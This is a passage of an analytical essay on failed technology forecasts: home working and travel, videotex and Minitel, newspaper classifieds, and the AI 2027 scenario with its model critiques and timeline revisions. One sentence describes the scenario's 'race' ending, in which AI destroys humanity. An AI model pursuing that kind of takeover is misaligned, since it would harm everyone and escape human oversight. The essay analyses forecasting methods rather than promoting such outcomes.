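In March 2020 governments closed offices to slow the spread of Covid-19, and within weeks much of the office workforce in rich countries was working from home. In the United States the share who usually worked from home tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching the range that Toffler had thought would transform society.

Hardly any of the technology was new. Skype had started in 2003 and had 663 million registered users by the end of 2010. The American share had stayed below 6% for some other reason, most likely employers' habits, as at Nilles's insurance company. Someone who works at home while her colleagues are in the office also misses things, and no worker could fix that alone. The closures removed this disadvantage by sending everyone home.

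The technology was good enough in 2020, but that does not mean it was good enough in 1980. In Britain, the share of the workforce who worked at or from home at least a day a week and needed both a telephone and a computer to do so rose from 3.7% in 1997 to 9.0% in 2010. Total home working at least a day a week rose less, from 11.3% to 15.3%, because home working that did not need both devices became less common. Better equipment therefore mattered. By 2019, though, equipment was probably no longer the main obstacle, and the share of people working from home stayed well above its old level after offices reopened.

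Americans drove 11% less in 2020 than in 2019, but pandemic closures also stopped trips to shops, schools and restaurants, so home working explains only part of the fall. By 2024 total driving was slightly above its 2019 level, although the share of people working at home had more than doubled.

Mokhtarian's estimate suggests why home working has not visibly reduced total travel. It implies a net saving of about 0.4% of household travel for each 1% of the workforce at home on a given day. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of American workers at home rose by 7.6 percentage points, which would cut travel by about 3%. The population grew by between 3% and 4% over the same years, enough to cancel the saving, and distance driven per person did fall by about 3%. The data are too rough to support such a close match, because the census figure misses people who go to the office most days and work at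 home on the others. But the figures are consistent with home working having saved some travel, though too little to show in the total.

### Whether the forecasters were only early

One defense of the early forecasts is that they were right about feasibility and wrong only about timing. Two cases support this. The insurance pilot worked in the 1970s, and the company accepted the idea three decades later. Toffler's threshold was reached in 2021, eleven years after his deadline.

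The defence that the forecasts were wrong only about timing works for the forecast that people would be able to work at home, but not for the forecast that this would empty the roads. Home working has reached the level that was supposed to bring great changes, and Americans drive as far as they did before. Cities and families, which Toffler expected home working to transform, are still recognisable. An error of timing can also be serious. A highway department that cancelled a road in 1980 because it expected commuters to stay at home soon would have had forty years of congestion.

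Nilles has a better case than Toffler, because his group wanted to reduce peak traffic, and total mileage is a poor measure of that. Someone who works at home until ten and then drives to the office covers the same distance but avoids the morning rush. Lyons lists this kind of shift as a separate effect of the technology. The figures above would not show it, and Government Executive noted in 2015 that telecommuting's effects on traffic were hard to quantify.

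Forecasters also sometimes underrated what was feasible. In the early 1990s the researchers Hepworth and Ducatel judged from the technology of the time that online grocery shopping had no prospect of developing alongside shops. By 2010 British shoppers were spending an estimated £4.8 billion a year on it, though that was only about 4% of grocery sales.

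## Forecasts of the home information service

Forecasters who expected people to work from home also expected them to have a terminal there. Around 1980, most of these forecasters had videotex in mind. A videotex system sent pages of text and simple pictures from a central computer, usually over a telephone line, to a television set or a small terminal. The user could send back requests, orders and messages. Teletext was cheaper but one-way, and was carried in the ordinary television signal. Britain's Post Office opened a public videotex service, Prestel, in 1979, and telephone companies and newspaper publishers in other rich countries soon began their own trials.

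### The 40% forecast

In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a study of teletext and videotex that Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues had made for the National Science Foundation. They estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story copied to HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list. The study separately forecast that close to 40% of households could be using one-way teletext by the early 1990s, as Walton (1982) reported in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*.

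The teletext forecast failed, because teletext never caught on in the United States. For years the videotex forecast seemed to be failing too. *The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991) notes that companies in the early 1980s had forecast that 4 to 25 million households would use videotex in 1990. In December 1990 about one million households, roughly 1% of the total, subscribed to a commercial service. But in August 2000 the Census Bureau found that 42% of American households had internet access at home.

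### Viewtron and Gateway

The newspaper chain Knight-Ridder and the telephone company AT&T opened Viewtron in south Florida in October 1983. Customers needed a television, a telephone line and a special terminal that cost $600 to $900, and paid $12 a month plus $1 an hour, according to a history by the journalism institute Poynter (2003). After a year, Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers. The service cost Knight-Ridder about $17 million in 1984.

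In 1985 Viewtron began selling its service to people who already owned a personal computer. Subscriptions rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in its last six months (Los Angeles Times, *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service*, 1986). The new subscribers did not use the service enough to make it profitable, and Knight-Ridder closed it in March 1986, after losses of $50 million in two and a half years (Los Angeles Times, *Old Demons at Bay*).

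Times Mirror, another newspaper company, had a similar experience with Gateway in southern California. Its managing editor, writing in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994), put subscriber turnover at roughly 60% a month. If all subscribers had been equally likely to leave, only about 6 in 100 would have remained after three months. In 1985 Gateway dropped its television keypad and switched to computer owners, but it reached only about 2,000 of them.

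Few computer owners could have subscribed. Americans had some 12 million computers at home in early 1986, but only about a million owners had a modem, which connects a computer to a telephone line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*. Poynter's history raises the possibility that the publishers gave up too soon. At Viewtron's rate of loss, waiting another ten years would have cost Knight-Ridder about $200 million. IBM and Sears did persist with their own service, Prodigy, and by 1994 had reportedly spent as much as $1 billion on it.

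### Free terminals in France

One videotex service did reach a mass public. The table compares it with the others, using figures for Prestel from Carlson's *A capsule history of online news and information systems* (1999) and for the rest from a US Commerce Department report (NTIA, 1988).

| Service | Terminals or subscribers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Minitel, France | 3.7 million | May 1988 |
| All consumer services, United States | just over 1 million | 1987 |
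| Bildschirmtext, West Germany | about 124,000 | July 1988 |
| Prestel, Britain | 65,000 | 1986 |
| CAPTAIN, Japan | 48,893, of which 18,394 in homes | January 1988 |

France's state telephone authority gave away the Minitel, a small screen with a keyboard, to replace its out-of-date printed telephone directories, so even households with no interest in electronic news had a use for the terminal. Outside firms supplied most of the other services, more than 7,300 of them by the end of 1987. The authority charged for their use by the minute on the telephone bill and passed the suppliers their share, about $240 million out of $510 million in 1987.

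By its own figures, the authority spent $309 on each free terminal, including distribution and network costs. It then earned $92 a year from the terminal and spent $22 a year on upkeep, a net $70 a year that recovered the initial expense in 4.4 years. An American publisher couldn't easily have done the same, because it didn't own the telephone network and so earned nothing from the calls.

A state network alone was not enough for wide adoption. The telephone authorities of Britain, West Germany and Japan also began their services as state monopolies, but their customers had to buy or rent equipment. CAPTAIN's basic terminal cost $300 to $400. Prestel peaked at about 95,500 terminals in a country of some 20 million households and closed in 1994, while Minitel ran until 2012.

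Some Americans wanted to copy Minitel, and the Commerce Department report presented it as proof that the United States was falling behind. LINK Resources, a market research firm cited in the same report, thought Minitel would not succeed in the United States. Americans already had good printed directories and efficient operators, so an electronic directory would not have attracted them.

### Messages and news

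Most of the publishers' services treated subscribers as readers. Gateway's managing editor wrote that the service was "about as interactive as a Renaissance fresco". The text-only services that had grown out of computer time-sharing gave customers more chance to talk to each other. In 1984 they had about 400,000 subscribers in the United States and Canada, while the services with graphics had about 5,000.

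Usage figures also suggest that consumers wanted to communicate with other people. The most popular part of The Source, one of the text services, was electronic messaging, and on GEnie, General Electric's service, it was the bulletin board for owners of Apple's Macintosh. In France, chat lines brought in 70% to 80% of the revenue from Minitel's pay-per-use services, although they accounted for only 16% of traffic on the whole system in 1986. That total included the directory and companies' internal use. Carey reviewed the decade's trials and ranked communication with other people and organisations first among the things consumers wanted.

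Gateway's data seem to contradict this, because its paying subscribers gave news the highest ratings. Gateway offered electronic mail, but its two or three thousand customers were too few to test it well. If 1% of the households in a town subscribe, a subscriber can write to about one friend in a hundred, but the news is equally good however many people subscribe. A small trial therefore makes publishing look better than messaging, whatever people would prefer on a large network. Publishers who drew conclusions about a mass market from small trials were treating the size of the network as fixed.

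Many trials were also free. Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist who had three teletext magazines at home as part of a project, pointed this out on the HUMAN-NETS mailing list within days of the 1982 forecast. He expected acceptance to change once companies charged, and doubted that he would pay for the service if he were an average consumer. He also warned that people would not want to tie up their only telephone line. Tying up the line became a major complaint at Gateway.

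### Computers bought for other reasons

The publishers assumed that the screen would be a television, that one company would own the service and choose its contents, and that few homes would have a computer. The last assumption was reasonable in 1982. Only 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, and growth was slower than some analysts expected. LINK Resources forecast 30% for 1992, and the Census Bureau found 23% in 1993. But by August 2000 the share was 51%. In 1995, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had expected about half of households to have a computer by 2000, and they recommended cheaper devices for the rest.

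People bought these computers to write letters and reports or to play games, which lowered the added cost of going online. Viewtron's first customers had to spend at least $600 on a terminal that did nothing else. Someone who already had a computer in 1988 needed only a modem for about $100 and software for about $75. France had removed the expense of a terminal by giving it away.

The other change was that the internet, until then mainly a network for universities and government agencies, opened to businesses and the public in the early 1990s. Anyone could put up a page or write to anyone else without a central operator's permission. Prestel's pages had been stored on the Post Office's computers, and subscribers to one American commercial service often could not write to subscribers to another. Shared standards removed the barrier between services. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts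 foresaw much of today's digital world* (2014) names slow speeds and the lack of common standards as the biggest obstacles to videotex.

These two trends interacted. Each home that went online gave others another household to write to, and so a further reason to connect or buy a computer. Between December 1998 and August 2000, the share of households with a computer rose by 9 percentage points and the share with internet access by 15, which means that many of the new connections were in homes that already had a computer. A forecaster who had projected the spread of home computers and videotex separately would have missed this interaction.

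### How right the forecast was

The match between the forecast 40% and the measured 42% depends partly on the date. Internet access rose from 26% of households in December 1998 to 42% in August 2000, or about nine points a year. At that steady rate, it would have been about 35% at the end of 1999. The institute's researchers also described an American home of 1998 in detail, and access that year was well below the 40% they forecast for the end of the century.

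They can claim to have been right about more than the number. They expected people to use the service for messages, shopping and finding information, and they warned that it would carry information about a household's habits out of the home. Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982) reports that they used "videotex" both in a narrow sense and for the whole "class of systems that provide electronic information to the home", including CompuServe and The Source. The web fits the broader definition. The publishers were more to blame than they were for assuming that readers only consume.

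But the wider the definition, the less useful the forecast was for deciding what to build. According to the study, the speed of adoption would depend mainly on whether advertisers paid enough to make the service cheap. In fact, households paid for their own computers and connections, and most advertisers followed once there was an audience. Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) reports that the study also forecast two-way cable in 10 million homes by 1990, up from 60,000 in 1981. In 2000, about nine in ten homes with internet access still used an ordinary telephone line.

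A telephone company that used the 40% figure to plan its capacity for 2000 would have done well, but a publisher that used it to justify investing in 1983 would have lost its money, because nearly all the growth came after 1990 and went to other firms. The forecast was right because it was more accurate about what people wanted than about the equipment, whereas Landsberg's energy projection for 1980 was right because its errors cancelled out.

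The American trade association for videotex came close in the same way. In 1988 it set out a "vision" in which half of North Americans would use videotex at least occasionally by 2000. By August 2000, about 44% of Americans were using the internet, at home or elsewhere. But the vision expressed an interested party's hope, the kind of promise that Geels and Smit treat as a bid for support, so the near match gives little reason to trust the association's other expectations.

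### Classified advertising

In April 1986 the Los Angeles Times reported that most newspaper executives "couldn't be more pleased" that videotex had failed, because many people had argued that it would soon make newspapers obsolete. Papers still attracted about 27% of all American advertising, the same share as in 1980. James Batten, Knight-Ridder's president, said the company had learned that pioneers sometimes get "arrows in the back".

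The executives had evidence for a narrower conclusion. People would not buy Viewtron's $600 terminal to read the news on a television, but subscriptions grew sevenfold in six months once the company dropped the terminal. Publishers also knew about chat. The figure for the French chat lines' revenue comes from the July 1987 report of a delegation that the American Newspaper Publishers Association sent to study Minitel.

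The danger to newspapers was the loss of classified advertising, the short notices in which readers offer each other jobs, cars and homes. Newspapers could charge well for these notices because a newspaper was the only cheap way to reach a whole town. The income helped to pay for reporting, although the notices would have worked without the news beside them. Once readers could reach each other directly, they had much less reason to pay a newspaper to print their notices.

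Publishers' plans in the 1990s accounted for part of this. The Gateway editor wrote in 1994 that publishers seemed to see the online business as reworking material already in their computers, and most were putting their papers on services such as Prodigy and America Online. But in 1995 six large papers pooled their job advertisements on a separate website, CareerPath, so they understood that classifieds could stand apart from news. They still assumed that advertisers would come to a newspaper first, since the site reproduced notices that employers had bought in print. Craigslist, which began that year as an email list in San Francisco, let people post most notices free. As late as 2003, Poynter's history called enhanced classifieds the foundation of many successful newspaper websites.

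The Newspaper Association of America's figures for print advertising show what followed.

| Year | Classified ($ billion) | All print advertising ($ billion) | Classified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 36% |
| 2000 | 19.6 | 48.7 | 40% |
| 2005 | 17.3 | 47.4 | 37% |
| 2009 | 6.2 | 24.8 | 25% |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 18.9 | 24% |

Some of the fall after 2005 came from the recession, which hit hiring and home and car sales especially hard. But classified revenue kept falling after the economy began to recover. Between 2000 and 2012 it fell by 76%, while other print advertising fell by about half. In 2022 American newspapers earned just under $10 billion from all print and digital advertising, about half of what classifieds alone had earned in 2000.

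## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Forecasters who projected home computers and online services separately missed that each helped the other spread. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, centres on a similar interaction. In it, AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. Within about a year this cycle leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The group later moved its dates several years further off and then closer again. In November 2026 it once more expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

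### How the group wrote the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, led the project. In August 2021 he had written a shorter scenario covering the years to 2026, which anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that they wrote the new scenario one period at a time, starting with the months to mid-2025. After reaching an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 people.

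The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they speed up AI research so much that AI passes human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. China steals the leading American system, and the two countries race and cut corners on safety. The group first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI destroys humanity, and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

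The group said its goal was predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a scenario. But the title names the most likely single year, which can be well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that it arrives after 2027. Kahn and Wiener made the same point about surprise-free projections in 1967.

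Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The other members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile. Many readers evidently missed this, because the group added a note about it to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

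### The supporting models

The group also published a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This forecast starts from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, at about 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

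The group's simpler method extended this trend from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, using a stricter success rate of 80%. Forecaster Eli Lifland chose ten years as the horizon that would mark a superhuman coder, while fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

The model then added the AI research speed-up, which is how many times faster research runs with the help of AI systems. The speed-up started at about 1.1 and rose as the systems approached the superhuman coder. AI progress also comes from computing power. In the model, AI did not speed up the growth of computing power, so the research speed-up was averaged with a fixed 1. If AI made research five times as fast, overall progress would be (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times as fast.

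The group preferred a second, more complicated method. It started with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and added time to close several gaps between passing such a test and doing the real job.

The group chose the date in the title before it built the detailed versions of these models alongside the story. A member has recalled that they first set the story in 2027 because that was his own median, which he based on arguments about training AI systems as agents and on a crude early version of the second method. A flaw in the models therefore weakens the published case for 2027 more than it weakens the group's original reasons.

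### A trend whose doublings keep shortening

The sharpest technical dispute concerns a curve to which the group gave about 45% of its weight. Under this curve the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings the elapsed time in months is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After any finite number of doublings n, 0.9ⁿ is still above zero, so the elapsed time t is always less than 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, counting from April 2025.

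The starting point and endpoint make surprisingly little difference. The table leaves out the research speed-up and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Start | Target | Doublings | Time if each is 10% shorter | Time if each takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Six weeks | 46 | just under 45 months | 206 months |

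A physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025, and this curve was one of its main targets. One reader had run the group's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

A curve that reaches infinity can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the group stopped using it once the horizon reached its target. The more serious problem is that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time divided by the rate of shortening. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, in October 2032. At 15% it would take 30 months, until October 2027. The group used 10% in every run, with no range, and gave little reason for that number, and the caption on one of its graphs listed 15%.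 Many of the model's other inputs had ranges, so the group made the same mistake as the economist in the thirty-year example, who allowed for doubt about growth but not about energy per unit of output.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group conceded that its reasoning about the curve had been underdeveloped but said it should have given the curve more weight. Its main argument is that METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. The group also thinks that very long tasks have more skills in common with each other than short ones do, so an AI needs to learn less to go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

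titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since even a task that takes a person a thousand years would require an extraordinarily powerful AI. The group answers that this confuses difficulty with human working time. An AI does not have to solve every possible problem to have an infinite horizon, only to match people on whatever they can do. The answer is a good one, and it gives a reason to expect doublings to shorten eventually. It does not show that they had begun to shorten by 2025 or that each would be 10% shorter than the last.

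METR's data could not show which curve was right either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the eleven data points, and both fit about equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030. The group agreed that many different curves fit the data.

### Errors in the model

titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had written that AI tools had made research only 3% to 30% faster. The group traced this to an error in its code. Correcting it alone moved the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

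For the second method, the write-up fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling that the forecasters had guessed, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Keepin had found a similar problem in the IIASA energy model, where limits entered by the team determined the results. One graph that the group circulated as its prediction did not come from the model either.

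The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections alone moved the simpler model's median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. titotal declined to offer an alternative date, arguing that a precise one would only make people overconfident, and advised plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people cannot avoid the question, since anyone who starts law school implicitly assumes that AI will not soon make the degree worthless. He added that "extreme uncertainty" is unclear, because spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years leads to very different plans from giving some weight to what AI companies expect. This argument supports putting numbers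 on one's uncertainty, but it is a weaker defence of a 300-line program, whose apparent rigour may persuade readers who would have discounted a guess.

### What the date depended on

The group stated only some of the assumptions whose failure would change the model's conclusion. It said that it was extending METR's trend and that AI would speed up research. It also published a forecast adjusted for geopolitics and the economy, but did not explain the adjustment.

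Other assumptions were harder to see. METR's trend comes from years in which companies rapidly increased their computing power and research staff, so extending it assumes that both keep growing about as fast. By February 2026 the group expected both to slow. The group also assumed that AI could replace a programmer once it reached some finite time horizon, but in August 2026 it wrote that there might be no such finite value. In the same update it made clear that its forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. A regulator who read the earlier dates as unconditional forecasts would have missed this, even though one of the scenario's two endings was about a slowdown.

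### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the group replaced its model and changed the milestone to an "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's date is about four and a half years later than the original model gave with his settings, although the comparison is rough because the milestones differ. The corrections described above account for about half of the difference. The group had also become less optimistic about how much AI was speeding up research. It now estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

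In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events and estimated that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's rapid takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

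The average combined very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the $18 billion forecast. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had wrongly drawn and circulated. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two thought these figures less reliable.

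In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists the reasons, so the effect of each can be estimated. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which on a plain doubling trend shortens a wait of 43 months by about 12. He had also lowered the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. Together these give 18 months, close to the actual change, although the real model is more complicated.

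Kokotajlo lowered the threshold as a matter of judgment, because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, had impressed him. The shorter doubling time came partly from new data, since METR had revised its test and measured several new models, and partly from a decision to extend the trend since 2024 and give less weight to the longer record. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, compared with the original seven. A 50-minute horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 29 hours after three years. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it reaches about 1,040 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

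### New yardsticks

By August the group had doubts about relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One was based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group preferred, was based on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at a constant rate.

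Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) at 5 months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 starting from 1.2 and September 2027 starting from 4.

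The doubling time estimate also relied on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues allowed for exaggeration, but argued that it would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models and thought it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

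All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the threshold for an automated coder, so their agreement is not evidence that the rest of the model is right. The group now judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

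### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

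Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence that METR could publish, mainly an index that combines scores on many benchmark tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says growth rose from roughly 15 to 29 points a year. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

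The estimated size of an acceleration depends on where the analyst says the new trend starts. Anthropic had shown this in the spring with the same kind of index. It found that growth had risen 1.86-fold with the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

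### Back to 2027

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

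| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrections and a new model with a smaller speed-up |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New measurements, a faster trend and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New yardsticks |
| November 2026 | Researcher likely in 2027 | Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate, extended forward |

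The first three rows give medians for an automated coder.

The November change relied more on new data than the others did. The group calculated from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The calculation was roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.32, and with the highest of its alternative estimates, 2.9, it gives 2.52. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching 1.7 or more by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

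The group judged this to be five months ahead of the scenario, although in August it had thought events were behind. The August grade averaged many quantities, while the November comparison used only the research speed-up, which was among the quantities running behind in February. Nobody can measure the speed-up directly, but the group's forecast dates have moved with its estimates of it, which went down and then up.

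To get new dates, the group extended several recent trends, with results mostly between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also ran its existing model and kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Those runs came from the unlikely tail of a model whose forecast had just proved wrong, and the group tried to work out why but reached no firm conclusion. The filtered runs may therefore match the speed-up and still be wrong about what follows it.

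The group has largely avoided assumption drag, since it changed its assumptions within days of new evidence. It instead risks relying too heavily on a recent trend. Landsberg extrapolated a sudden fall in fuel use in the early 1980s, but the decline stalled when fuel became cheap again. The group similarly extrapolated Anthropic's acceleration after about a year. Unlike Landsberg, the group has a mechanism that should keep progress accelerating, if AI is the main cause of the acceleration.

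In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written the day before the group's update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that METR's report had surprised so many people, including METR's own staff. He pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its technical report on its Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier. He thought that anyone who sharply revised their expectations because of METR's report must have misjudged the pace before.

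### What the redactions leave unchecked

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

According to 凤凰网, the removed material includes the evidence against faster growth in training compute. The group's forecast depends heavily on this point. If Anthropic had spent more on computing, its models could have improved twice as fast without any speedup from AI, and the gains would not be self-reinforcing. Outsiders also cannot check the 80% share, which METR itself called a guess, or the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters for whether the acceleration can continue. The full report might not resolve these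 questions, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

An earlier report illustrates how public and private versions can differ. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

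Future estimates may be even less reliable. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on more and more of the index's benchmarks, so further improvement is harder to see. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

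## How often unstated assumptions explain a failed forecast

It is too early to score *AI 2027* on its main claim, but the other five cases have outcomes. The table shows one prominent forecast from each case.

| Forecast | What forecasters held fixed | What changed | Error | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use in 2000 (made in 1972) | Energy use per unit of output | The relation between energy and output | 95% too high | Weak: Shell's planners had imagined an oil crisis |
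| Solar capacity in 2024 (2010) | Policy, and yearly additions near the latest level | Policy, and an interaction between cost and sales | Too low by a factor of 12 | Yes: Wright described falling costs in 1936 |
| Processor speed in 2010 (2001) | The steady fall in voltage | The relation between transistor size and speed | 3.5 times too high | Yes: Dennard in 1974, Gelsinger in 2001 |
| Home working and travel (1980) | The number and length of trips | An interaction: people who commuted less could live further away | Home working in 2010 under half the level expected, and traffic grew | Mostly later in the 1980s |
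| Home videotex in 2000 (1982) | Few homes with a computer | The number of home computers, and an interaction with the internet | About right for 2000, but companies' forecasts for 1990 were 4 to 25 times too high | Yes: Weinstein doubted in 1982 that people would pay |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | How fast doublings shorten, and growth in computing power and staff | Not yet known | Open | Yes: titotal's critique came two months later |

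Forecasters erred in both directions, overestimating energy use and clock speed but greatly underestimating solar power. Some also corrected themselves faster than others. Dupree cut his energy forecast within three years. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had lagged behind actual growth for fifteen years running, according to strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks*.

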